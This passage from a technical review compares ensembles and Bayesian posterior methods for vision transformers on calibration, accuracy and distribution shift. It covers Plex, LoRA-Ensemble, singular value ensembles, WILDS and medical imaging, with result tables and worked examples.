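For member $i$, BatchEnsemble scales the input by $s_i$, applies the shared matrix and scales the result by $r_i$. For a 768 × 768 matrix, each member adds 1,536 parameters instead of 589,824. Every member still needs its own pass through the layers that use BatchEnsemble. The members are fixed networks, so the method is an ensemble and does not fit a posterior.

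### Plex

Tran and colleagues introduced Plex in 2022. It combines BatchEnsemble in some of the later layers with a new heteroscedastic last layer, which learns how noisy the labels are for each kind of image. Plex uses BatchEnsemble in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but adds the new last layer only at fine-tuning. Tran and colleagues evaluated ViTs with up to 325 million weights on 139 vision metrics, covering accuracy, calibration, selective prediction, unfamiliar classes and learning from few examples. The full combination had the best average rank.

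On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the ordinary ViTs already had ECEs below 2.5%, and Plex roughly halved them on average. On six test sets with changed images or new human labels, the paper reports an improvement of roughly 3%. This probably means percentage points, since *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) lists an ECE on ImageNet-C of 5% for an ordinary ViT-Large and 2% for the Plex version. If so, Plex reduced ECE more in absolute terms on the shifted sets, because it was higher there to begin with.

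Tran and colleagues also compared ensembles with larger models. Moving from a small ViT to ViT-Base, or from ViT-Base to ViT-Large, takes about as much computation as running four of the smaller networks, or four times that of one. The larger single models tended to beat the ensembles of four smaller ones on ImageNet accuracy and on a score combining all the reliability metrics.

A larger model with ordinary training may also be a better choice than a Bayesian ViT that averages four draws. In Wieczorek and colleagues' 2025 study of questions about photographs, the large model with ordinary training could answer more questions at 1% risk than either a smaller model trained with IVON or an ensemble of smaller models. Someone with spare computation at prediction time should therefore consider a larger model before averaging several predictions from a smaller one.

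On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble worked better when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning than when added only at fine-tuning. The same was true of ordinary ensembles, as expected, since shared pretraining makes their members less diverse. Last-layer methods did about equally well either way.

### Plex on a ViT with 22 billion weights

Dehghani and colleagues added Plex's components to ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, and calibration became much worse. The accuracy, NLL and ECE below are averages over 16 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities, so the ECEs do not describe calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The last column compares the predictions with the spread of labels that several people gave each image in ImageNet ReaL-H.

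| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | NLL, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 70.1% | 1.28 | 5% | 1.09 |
| Plex, Large | 71.3% | 1.21 | 2% | 1.03 |
| ViT-22B | 83.7% | 0.63 | 1% | 1.21 |
| ViT-22B with BatchEnsemble | 81.0% | 0.98 | 18% | 0.94 |
| ViT-22B with BatchEnsemble and heteroscedastic last layer | 80.9% | 0.97 | 17% | 0.93 |

This does not show that ensembling harms very large models. Because pretraining ViT-22B was so expensive, Dehghani and colleagues added BatchEnsemble only at fine-tuning, which had already done worse in the Plex study. They also used just two members and applied BatchEnsemble throughout the network instead of in a few late layers. They suggest three explanations: fine-tuning alone may not be enough to learn the new components properly, the search for training settings may have been too coarse, and the components may need extra measures to keep training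 stable at this size.

The large ECE probably comes from underconfidence. Overconfidence could produce an ECE of 18% at 81% accuracy only if the model's average confidence on corrupted images were about 99%. Underconfidence would also fit the better score on human labels, which improves when a model spreads probability over several plausible classes. Temperature scaling might have removed much of the calibration error, but the comparison does not include it.

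### LoRA-Ensemble

LoRA-Ensemble gives each member its own low-rank addition to the attention matrices of one frozen ViT:

$$W_i=W_0+B_iA_i.$$

Each member also has its own head. The matrix $B_i$ starts at zero, so every member begins with exactly the pretrained attention weights. BatchEnsemble instead multiplies the pretrained weights by random factors from the start, which may be one reason adding it at fine-tuning causes problems.

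Halbheer and colleagues used a ViT-Base with 32 × 32-pixel patches. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results, with 16 members in each ensemble. The last column shows each method's lowest ECE across the several temperatures they tried.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Lowest ECE with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ViT | 76.6% | 14.5% | 1.18 | 2.9% |
| Single ViT with LoRA | 79.6% | 1.4% | 0.67 | 1.3% |
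| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.1% | 5.5% | 1.14 | 5.7% |
| 16 separately fine-tuned ViTs | 79.8% | 10.0% | 0.75 | 1.9% |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.5% | 3.5% | 0.59 | 1.8% |

Most of the improvement in ECE came from LoRA. A single ViT with LoRA was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 ordinary ones. LoRA-Ensemble had a higher ECE than the single LoRA network, but the best NLL and accuracy in the table. Limiting the number of trainable weights seems to matter, because raising the single LoRA network's rank from 8 to 128 increased its ECE to 8.0%.

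Temperature scaling removes most of the differences in ECE, but LoRA-Ensemble still has the lowest NLL. Its best NLL across the temperatures tried was 0.56, compared with 0.68 for the single LoRA network and 0.72 for the separate ViTs. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each uses the best of several fixed temperatures instead of one fitted on held-out images.

### When averaging makes calibration worse

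The single LoRA network was slightly underconfident on CIFAR-100. If each member is 79.6% accurate and 79% confident on average, the gap is 0.6 points. Averaging the members' predictions raises accuracy to 82.5%, because they make partly different mistakes, but it cannot raise average confidence above 79%. The gap would therefore grow to at least 3.5 points, which is the expected calibration error (ECE) that Halbheer and colleagues measured. The best temperature they tried for LoRA-Ensemble was 0.8, which raises confidence.

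On the skin-lesion dataset, the LoRA networks were overconfident, and averaging their predictions reduced the ECE from 8.5% for a single ViT with LoRA to 3.7% for LoRA-Ensemble.

| Method, skin lesions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ViT | 84.1% | 13.9% | 1.14 |
| Single ViT with LoRA | 83.2% | 8.5% | 0.57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.7% | 9.9% | 0.63 |
| 16 separately fine-tuned ViTs | 85.8% | 10.5% | 0.54 |
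| LoRA-Ensemble | 88.0% | 3.7% | 0.34 |

LoRA-Ensemble lost its lead in accuracy on a smaller ViT with 22 million weights, where it scored 90.4% and an ensemble of 16 separate networks scored 91.5%. The separate networks also had the better Brier score, but LoRA-Ensemble still had the better ECE (4.7% against 6.1%) and NLL. Halbheer and colleagues conclude that LoRA-Ensemble's advantage grows with model size. But the smaller ViT used 16 × 16-pixel patches and the larger one 32 × 32, so patch size could also explain the change. The smaller model was more accurate with every method, which makes it the more relevant baseline for a medical user.

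### Changing only the singular values

A newer method shares even more of the network. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, factor each pretrained weight matrix as

$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are fixed directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains each direction's strength, called its singular value. Each member learns its own singular values and biases and has its own head. The singular values start within about 1% of the pretrained ones. For a 768 × 768 matrix in ViT-Base, each member needs only 768 singular values.

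Turkoglu and colleagues tested four-member ensembles based on small ViTs. On the pet photographs, they trained for only about 200 steps to simulate a user with limited computing power.

| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | NLL | Pets accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ViT | 82.1% | 6.2% | 0.65 | 81.4% | 8.6% | 0.61 |
| Single ViT, singular values only | 82.6% | 1.1% | 0.57 | 87.2% | 1.9% | 0.40 |
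| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.6% | 5.3% | 0.74 | 25.9% | 6.1% | 2.53 |
| Four separate ViTs | 85.4% | 3.9% | 0.50 | 89.2% | 13.3% | 0.43 |
| BatchEnsemble | 82.9% | 2.9% | 0.57 | 70.5% | 48.7% | 1.75 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 88.2% | 1.1% | 0.37 | 86.1% | 9.0% | 0.49 |
| Singular value ensemble | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.47 | 90.1% | 2.2% | 0.30 |

As with LoRA, restricting what one network could learn improved its ECE more than combining four ordinary networks did. So if a study fine-tunes its Bayesian model with a better method than it uses for its ensemble, an improvement that seems to come from the posterior could come from the fine-tuning method.

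The models were also underconfident on the pet photographs. The separate ViTs were 89.2% accurate, so they could be overconfident by at most 10.8 points, and their ECE of 13.3% must come at least partly from underconfidence. The same reasoning applies to BatchEnsemble's ECE of 48.7%, which again resulted from adding BatchEnsemble to a pretrained network and fine-tuning only briefly.

The singular value ensemble depends on good pretraining. With random starting weights, it was the worst method on CIFAR-100, because the fixed directions carried no useful information.

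### Random rounding as a rival to a posterior

In *Ex Uno Pluria*, Nam and Lee (2024) made an ensemble from one trained network, rather than from separate training runs, by randomly rounding its weights to low-precision values. If the nearest available values are 0.3 and 0.4, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4 with 70% probability and 0.3 otherwise. Each rounding gives a slightly different network. The method needs no further training and estimates no curvature, and Nam and Lee state that it is not Bayesian.

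Researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP ViT on ImageNet using IVON and SWAG, then compared draws from each posterior with random rounding around the same mean network.

| Training method | Prediction | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVON | Mean network | 0.489 | 3.7% |
| IVON | Draws from the posterior | 0.475 | 2.6% |
| IVON | Random rounding to 5 bits | 0.472 | 2.3% |
| SWAG | Mean network | 0.488 | 3.4% |
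| SWAG | Draws from the posterior | 0.477 | 2.1% |
| SWAG | Random rounding to 5 bits | 0.473 | 2.1% |

The IVON and SWAG posteriors both improved on their mean networks, but random rounding did at least as well. On these two measures, their learned variances had no visible advantage over noise whose size was set by the storage format. The amount of noise still mattered, since 4-bit random rounding around a network trained with SGD gave an NLL of 0.526, worse than the unrounded network's 0.492. Nam and Lee did not measure coverage, where IVON had its clearest advantage in Wieczorek and colleagues' experiments. They also did not test temperature scaling or an ensemble of separately fine-tuned networks.

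### Six direct comparisons

The following studies use image data to compare transformers that have a posterior over their weights with ensembles of separately trained transformers. Monte Carlo dropout counts as a posterior here.

| Study | Data | Posterior methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinquin and colleagues (2021) | MNIST | Variational inference, Laplace, dropout | Dropout had better ECE and NLL than the ensemble; the other methods were less accurate |
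| Chen and Li (2023) | CIFAR-10 | Variational inference, last-layer Laplace, dropout | Ensemble had the best accuracy and NLL |
| Franchi and colleagues (2024) | ImageNet | Laplace, ABNN | Both had lower ECE than the ensemble |
| Halbheer and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, skin lesions | Dropout | Ensemble had better accuracy and NLL; dropout had lower ECE |
| Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) | Questions about photographs | IVON, dropout | IVON was similar to the ensemble on ECE and coverage |
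| Turkoglu and colleagues (2026) | Four small image datasets | Dropout | Ensemble had better accuracy and NLL on all four |

The MNIST result is weak evidence for dropout because the 30-member ensemble's NLL was suspiciously poor. Franchi and colleagues' ensemble was probably underconfident, and they didn't use temperature scaling in their comparison. The 2025 study provides the best evidence for a posterior, but its model processes text as well as images.

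Five of the six studies appear to have matched pretraining across methods. Two trained every network from scratch, and three fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model. In the sixth, by Franchi and colleagues, differences in accuracy suggest that the methods may have started from different networks. No study included an ensemble of separately pretrained ViTs, the stronger kind in Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiments.

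None of the studies gave the methods equal computation. Each ensemble required several training runs, while the posterior methods usually needed one. Posterior methods can need more computation at prediction time, as in the 2025 study, where IVON used 64 forward passes and the ensemble used three.

Only Halbheer and colleagues varied the temperature for both a posterior method, dropout, and an ensemble, and they did so only on CIFAR-100. Before this adjustment, dropout had a lower ECE than the ensemble (5.5% against 10.0%). At the best temperatures they tried, the ensemble had the lower ECE (1.9% against 5.7%) and the lower NLL (0.72 against 1.11). This is the closest of the six to a fair test, and the ensemble did clearly better. But dropout is a crude approximation to the posterior, and it also did poorly on pretrained ViTs in Turkoglu and colleagues' experiments.

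Bayesian LoRA would be harder for ensembles to beat. On a multiple-choice science test for a language model with 7 billion weights, Turkoglu and colleagues report an ECE of 3.6% and an NLL of 0.40 for BLoB with ten draws, compared with 9.9% and 0.83 for an ensemble of three. Their singular value ensemble of 16 came close to BLoB, at 3.8% and 0.43. Their image experiments did not include BLoB or any other Bayesian version of LoRA.

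## Does better calibration survive distribution shift?

Calibration usually gets worse under distribution shift, whether or not the model is Bayesian. In the most extensive comparison, which used convolutional image classifiers, several Bayesian methods stayed better calibrated than a single ordinary network on corrupted images, but one became worse. The method with the lowest ECE on clean images had almost twice the ECE of an ensemble on badly corrupted ones. Most studies of ViTs report that Bayesian methods improve calibration under shift, but most of these studies use small networks or leave out temperature scaling.

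### Why averaging could help

Networks that fit the same training labels can still disagree about other kinds of images. The same posterior over the weights produces predictions whose spread varies from one test image to another.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a logit of $3+wx$, where $x$ measures a colour tint absent from every training image. The labels then carry no information about $w$, so its posterior equals its prior, say a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On an image without the tint, every draw from the posterior gives a confidence of 0.95. On an image from a new scanner with $x=4$, the logits have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, and the confidence averaged over draws falls to about 0.75. An ordinary network trained with weight decay sets $w$ to zero and gives a confidence of 0.95 on both images.

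The lower confidence improves calibration only if accuracy also falls. If the tint reduces accuracy to 75%, the average is well calibrated and the ordinary network is overconfident by 20 points. If accuracy stays at 95%, the average is underconfident by 20 points.

### When an accurate posterior makes predictions worse

In the tint example, the draws of $w$ fall equally on both sides of zero, so averaging lowers confidence but keeps the predicted class. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that averaging can change the predicted class in a network with nonlinear units.

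Take images whose 25 border pixels are black, with a value of zero, throughout the training set. A network has 100 hidden units, and the rest of the image contributes 1 to each:

$$h_j=\max\Bigl(0,\;1+\sum_{k=1}^{25}w_{jk}x_k\Bigr),\qquad \text{logit}=2-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}h_j.$$

On training images, every $h_j$ is 1 and the logit is 1, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.73 whatever the border weights $w_{jk}$ are. The posterior over these weights is therefore the same as the prior, again with a standard deviation of 1.

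Now suppose a test image has a white border, so its 25 pixels all equal 1. The border adds a random number with a standard deviation of 5 to each unit. The maximum sets negative values to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so the average $h_j$ rises from 1 to about 2.5 and the logit falls to about −0.5. Roughly 95% of the sampled networks choose the wrong class, and the average probability of the correct class is 0.37. Disagreement among the networks gives little warning because nearly all of them make the same mistake. The ordinary network's border weights are zero, so it still gives the correct class a probability of 0.73.

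Black borders are a special case. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever all the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation. Along the corresponding direction, the posterior over the first layer's weights is identical to the prior, whereas ordinary training sets the weights to zero. For convolutional networks, the relation has to hold within every small patch. A ViT also begins by applying one learned matrix to every patch, so the argument should carry over, but their experiments used only fully connected and convolutional networks.

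Those experiments sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that takes a great deal of computation. For a convolutional ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average was more than five points more accurate than an ordinary network on clean images. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. Random noise, which breaks relations between pixels, did more harm than rotating or moving the image, which tends to preserve them. A smaller Bayesian convolutional network, trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, was nearly 20 points less accurate than both an ordinary network and an ensemble.

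Making the posterior colder did not solve the problem. Izmailov and colleagues tried a temperature of 0.01, about the same as in Wieczorek and colleagues' IVON experiment with ViT-Base. It helped with some kinds of noise but brought little improvement on average. A better remedy was a prior for the first layer with the covariance

$$\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{images}}+\epsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{images}}$ is the covariance of the training pixels or patches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This prior is narrow in directions where the training images hardly vary, so the unconstrained weights stay near zero. It made the Bayesian average competitive with an ensemble on several shifts, though the average still lost to a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast.

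Methods that need less computation largely avoid the problem. In an ensemble of ordinary networks, the weights that the training data do not constrain are near zero in each network, and SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout stay close to one such network. These methods are more robust here partly because they miss some of the width of the true posterior. A more accurate approximation of the posterior therefore may not give better predictions on changed images.

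Fine-tuning a pretrained ViT with a prior centred on the pretrained weights makes unconstrained weights scatter around useful values instead of zero. The prior's width still matters because it determines how widely they scatter. Izmailov and colleagues did not test this case.

### Accuracy and calibration on corrupted images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is an influential comparison of popular methods on shifted data. According to Seligmann and colleagues, it found that ensembles did best and stochastic variational inference did worst. In 2023, they extended the comparison to newer methods, including SWAG and an early version of IVON.

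Their results for a convolutional ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 include calibration figures, which are missing from the main results of Izmailov and colleagues. "Corrupted" means the most severe of the five corruption levels in CIFAR-10-C. Bayes by Backprop is the older form of variational inference that IVON was designed to improve on.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted |
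|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.5% | 4.5% | 68.9% | 21.7% | 1.49 |
| Ensemble | 94.4% | 1.0% | 73.3% | 7.5% | 0.94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 0.8% | 62.9% | 14.1% | 1.31 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 4.2% | 69.6% | 1.8% | 0.93 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 20.3% | 1.43 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 89.8% | 4.6% | 58.4% | 26.8% | 2.41 |
| IVON, early version | 84.2% | 2.5% | 61.7% | 8.6% | 1.20 |
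| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 90.3% | 6.9% | 59.2% | 5.5% | 1.23 |

The near-exact posterior in the last row is about ten points less accurate than the ordinary network on corrupted images, but its probabilities are better, with an ECE a quarter as high and a lower NLL. The accuracy gap may partly reflect how the networks were trained, since the Markov chain used no data augmentation. The chain trails the ordinary network even on clean images here, whereas it beat the one in Izmailov and colleagues' comparison.

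Some of the best figures also depend on errors cancelling out. SWAG was underconfident by 4.2 points on clean images and overconfident by 1.2 points on corrupted ones. The Markov chain went from 6.8 points underconfident to 5.4 points overconfident. Every method in the table moved towards overconfidence as the images deteriorated, but these two started out the most underconfident. SWAG's NLL, which matches the ensemble's, is better evidence for the method.

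Dropout had the lowest ECE on clean images, at 0.8%, but its ECE rose to 14.1% on corrupted ones. That was still lower than the ordinary network's 21.7%, although dropout was also six points less accurate. Bayes by Backprop was worse than the ordinary network on every measure. None of these figures includes temperature scaling.

### New cameras, years and laboratories

Seligmann and colleagues' main experiments used WILDS. All the image classifiers were convolutional, and the only transformers in the study read text. For images, they fine-tuned pretrained networks on three tasks:

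- iWildCam: identifying 182 animal species, with test photographs from new camera locations.
- FMoW: identifying 62 kinds of buildings and land use in satellite images from later years, scored on the world region with the lowest accuracy.
- RxRx1: identifying which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, with test images from new laboratory batches.

Each cell below gives the accuracy and then the signed ECE in percentage points, where a negative number means overconfidence. The Laplace approximation, Bayes by Backprop and IVON were applied only to the last layer.

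| Method | iWildCam | FMoW, worst region | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.8%, −14.0 | 31.0%, −52.6 | 8.3%, −26.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0%, −13.8 | 30.7%, −52.0 | 8.3%, −28.8 |
| SWAG | 73.3%, −11.7 | 30.8%, −50.0 | 8.6%, −30.1 |
| Laplace | 69.4%, −5.2 | 21.2%, −59.0 | 1.0%, −9.9 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 71.8%, −9.3 | 30.6%, −44.8 | 3.8%, −4.5 |
| IVON, early version | 72.5%, −8.4 | 30.0%, −51.4 | 0.3%, −0.9 |
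| Ensemble | 75.2%, −1.5 | 34.2%, −27.1 | 12.2%, −6.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 76.3%, −0.8 | 35.3%, −25.3 | 12.1%, −7.3 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 76.2%, −3.3 | 33.8%, −27.0 | 12.6%, −7.8 |

The ensemble was more accurate than every individual Bayesian model on all three tasks, and usually much less overconfident. The exceptions were on RxRx1, where IVON and Bayes by Backprop had smaller calibration errors but were far less accurate. IVON was almost perfectly calibrated on that task but classified only 0.3% of images correctly. On satellite images, the ensemble's probabilities were still untrustworthy even with the overconfidence halved, because its average confidence was 61% and it was right only about a third of the time.

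On iWildCam, the advantage of a last-layer posterior survived the shift. At familiar camera locations, the signed error was −10.4 points for the ordinary network and −2.6 for the Laplace approximation. At new locations it was −14.0 and −5.2, so the gap stayed at about eight or nine points.

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that Bayesian fine-tuning of the last layers significantly improves accuracy and calibration under shift, but their image results support this only in part. The large gains in accuracy were on text tasks. On the three image tasks, last-layer Bayes by Backprop consistently reduced overconfidence, but accuracy rose by one point on iWildCam, stayed about the same on FMoW and fell by more than half on RxRx1.

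Making each member of an ensemble Bayesian added little to accuracy. It mainly lowered confidence further, which improves calibration only while the ensemble is overconfident. On iWildCam, an ensemble of Laplace models became underconfident by 4.6 points.

Ensembling did not help the text transformers. When they classified online comments as toxic or not, accuracy for the worst-served group was 42.0% with ordinary training, 41.9% with an ensemble and 53.7% with last-layer Bayes by Backprop. All three were overconfident by about 35 points. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble failed because its members started from the same pretrained weights and stayed close together. But the convolutional ensembles also shared pretrained weights, and they improved a great deal. In Halbheer and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of fine-tuned ViTs improved accuracy on ordinary images, so the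 text result may not apply to ViTs.

### Conflicting results for the Laplace approximation

Daxberger and colleagues had earlier reported much better results for a last-layer Laplace approximation on five WILDS datasets. The approximation was significantly better calibrated than the ordinary network and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted images. They tuned both the temperature and the width of the prior on validation images from the training distribution, so neither temperature scaling nor the Laplace approximation used information about the shift.

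Daxberger and colleagues started from networks released by the creators of WILDS and used 10,000 draws to make predictions. Seligmann and colleagues, who trained their own networks and used ten draws, attribute the difference in results mainly to the starting networks.

Using too few draws explains some of the poor results. On RxRx1, increasing the draws from 10 to 100 raised the Laplace model's accuracy from 1.0% to 6.1% and reduced its overconfidence to 2.8 points. On FMoW, 1,000 draws raised accuracy only from about 21% to 24%, still well below the ordinary network's 31%. A Gaussian that is too wide could explain this pattern, because it would let random changes in the last layer outweigh what the network had learned. The Laplace approximation can stay calibrated under shift, but this depends on the width of the prior and on using enough draws.

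### Results on vision transformers

Three of the studies already discussed give ECEs for ViTs with a posterior on changed images.

| Network and images | ECE without a posterior | ECE with a posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Small ViT, CIFAR-10-C average (Dao and colleagues) | 24.3% | 17.5%, last-layer Laplace |
| Small ViT with kernel attention, most corrupted CIFAR-10 images (Chen and Li) | 20.9% | 15.5%, Monte Carlo dropout |
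| CLIP with a ViT-Base, ImageNet-R (Baumann and colleagues) | 5.2%, or 4.8% with temperature scaling | 1.8%, BayesVLM |

All three improved. But in the first study, the ViT with a posterior was worse calibrated on corrupted images than the ordinary ViT was on clean ones (17.5% against 12.5%). In the second, dropout reduced ECE by about 70% on clean images but by only about a quarter on the most corrupted ones, where Gaussian process attention did only slightly better.

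The CLIP result is the strongest because it includes temperature scaling and a full-sized network. But CLIP probably saw many drawings and artworks during pretraining, so ImageNet-R is less of a change for it than for a ViT trained on ImageNet photographs. Plex, an ensemble method, also lowered a ViT-Large's ECE on corrupted images.

IVON improved ViT-Base on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, but this doesn't show whether the gains would last on corrupted images or photographs from a new source. That may depend on how cold the posterior is.

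### Medical images from a new hospital or country

Accuracy can fall sharply when a classifier is used at a new hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a tumour classifier for Camelyon17 tissue images that was 96.6% accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at two others. If its average confidence had stayed near 97%, it would have been overconfident by about 18 and 29 percentage points at those two hospitals. The size of the drop may depend on architecture. Seligmann and colleagues point out that the most accurate entries on the public Camelyon17 leaderboard include a ViT, which does not use the batch normalisation that caused much of their own convolutional network's decline.

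*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* addresses variational networks that are overconfident on unfamiliar data. It attributes the overconfidence to approximations that make the posterior too narrow. Izmailov and colleagues described the reverse problem, in which the true posterior stays wide and harms accuracy. Both problems occurred on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the first with Bayes by Backprop and the second with the Markov chain.

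The proposed remedy adds a training penalty for confident errors and for correct predictions with high uncertainty. After training, it fits two temperatures, one for each of two regions defined by confidence and uncertainty. The paper reports better calibration on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesions, including on small and unbalanced datasets, but none of these tasks involves applying a trained model to images from a new hospital.

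Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Scattering*, did test such moves, and included features from a ViT. Their tasks involve predicting a number instead of a class:

- the area of a skin lesion, with training images from Austria and test images from Australia;
- the area covered by cell nuclei in tissue images, with test images from another institution;
- the wealth of a location in Africa from satellite images, with test images from other countries.

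They propose a simple baseline that learns no image features at all. A scattering transform passes the image through wavelets, which are fixed filters that respond to patterns of a particular size and direction. It takes the absolute value of the result, may repeat both steps once, and averages over the image:

$$S(f)=\int\bigl|\,|f*\psi_1|*\psi_2\,\bigr|(u)\,du.$$

Here $f$ is the image, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are two wavelets, $*$ is convolution and $u$ is a position in the image. Many pairs of wavelets give many features, which a Gaussian process turns into a prediction with an uncertainty. Formulas fix the wavelet filters in advance, so the filters cannot overfit images from the training hospital.

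Fichera and colleagues trained every model on 1,000 images and tested it on 250, with five random splits. The table gives the typical prediction error (RMSE) and then the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Lower is better for both.

| Method | Skin lesions | Cell nuclei | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | 815, 1.52 | 635, 1.33 | 0.90, 1.54 |
| Ensemble of five small convolutional networks | 626, 12.49 | 475, 11.00 | 0.63, 7.77 |
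| Gaussian process on features from DINOv2, a ViT-Base | 730, 1.80 | 447, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.93 |
| Gaussian process on scattering features | 543, 1.34 | 392, 0.82 | 0.64, 1.06 |

The scattering figures for skin lesions come from a separate experiment on the method's settings. On skin lesions, the ViT features gave smaller errors than the trivial baseline but a worse NLL, so a Gaussian process on top of a strong pretrained ViT did not guarantee useful uncertainty estimates in a new country. The ViT features did well on the other two tasks. The ensemble's predictions were reasonably accurate but extremely overconfident, as expected for networks trained from start to finish on 1,000 images. The ensemble is therefore a weak stand-in for an ensemble of fine-tuned ViTs.

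Fichera and colleagues report the best-performing settings for each Gaussian process method. If they selected these on the shifted test images, the results are somewhat optimistic. They also found that the marginal likelihood, which can be used to set the width of a Laplace prior without validation images, was a poor guide to performance under shift. On skin lesions, more flexible Gaussian processes fitted the training data better by this measure but often had a worse NLL on images from the new country.

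None of these medical studies tests a ViT classifier with a posterior over its weights at a new hospital.

### Letting the posterior depend on the test image

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, argue that the distribution over the weights should change when an unfamiliar image arrives. Their method, VIDS, replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on the training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and the test image $x^*$:

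$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\sum_y\log p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\Bigr).$$

The inner sums run over all possible classes, so the prior uses no labels. With two classes, each image multiplies the prior by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives one of them. For the test image, weights that give $p = 0.5$ get a factor of 0.25, while weights that give $p = 0.99$ get a factor of about 0.01. The prior therefore favours networks that are unsure about the test image. The training labels can outweigh this effect if the image resembles the training set, but do little to counter it otherwise.

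The formula could also make a classifier underconfident on familiar images. Each labelled training image contributes $p(1-p)$ through the prior and $p$ through the likelihood, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct class. The product $p^2(1-p)$ is largest at $p=2/3$, so a classifier flexible enough to fit every training image separately would settle at 67% confidence on images it could classify perfectly. Real classifiers are less flexible, but the risk is worth measuring.

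In practice, VIDS first trains an ordinary network, then freezes everything except the prediction layer. A second network receives the average features of the training images and the features of the test image, and outputs a Gaussian mean and variance for each weight in the prediction layer. To imitate shifts during training, VIDS draws many small random samples from the training set, since small samples often differ from the full set by chance. A penalty discourages uneven performance across these samples. Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough samples, at least one is likely to resemble the test distribution. The basic version of this guarantee assumes that every kind of test image already occurs in the training data, an assumption that images from a new scanner may violate.

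On a synthetic classification problem with a gap in the training data, VIDS had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error of four methods. The main results for images report only accuracy. A small convolutional network with VIDS was the most accurate in all six tests, three on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and three on photographs of faces. In each test, 10% of the training images came from the shifted distribution. The three competing methods all base uncertainty on distance from the training data, and none was an ensemble.

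Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026), in *VIDS-Seg*, provide a comparison with an ensemble, though on a different task. They trained a convolutional network to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images of adults, then tested it on children. Accuracy held up in older children but fell in infants. *VIDS-Seg* reports the correlation between the uncertainty at each pixel and the error there (higher is better). All figures below include a temperature fitted on adults.

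| Method | Infants | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| VIDS-Seg | 0.62 | 0.61 |

VIDS-Seg located its errors better than the ensemble in both groups. Its lead was slightly smaller in infants, the group that differed most from the training data, so the benefit may come from a generally better uncertainty map and not from adapting to the shift.

Fischer and Özkan Elsen also state that a standard Bayesian network cannot raise its uncertainty for an image far from the training data, because the posterior does not depend on the image. The tint example contradicts this, since a fixed posterior gave 0.95 confidence on a familiar image and 0.75 on an unfamiliar one. A fixed posterior fails to raise uncertainty when it is too narrow in the relevant direction, or when it covers only the last layer and the earlier layers give both images the same features. VIDS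 can correct the first problem but not the second, because it also relies on fixed features.

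## Can these models recognise images unlike anything they were trained on?

A classifier trained on 100 classes has to choose one of them even when a photograph shows something else. Its uncertainty should then be high, so that a person looks at the image. ViTs with extensive pretraining can detect such images well, but there is little evidence that a posterior over the weights is the reason. In one test of fine-tuned ViTs, Monte Carlo dropout did no better than a single network.

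### Splitting the entropy

The entropy calculation that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty has a short formula. If $p_m$ holds the class probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar p$ is their average over $M$ networks, then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+\Bigl[H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)\Bigr],\qquad H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

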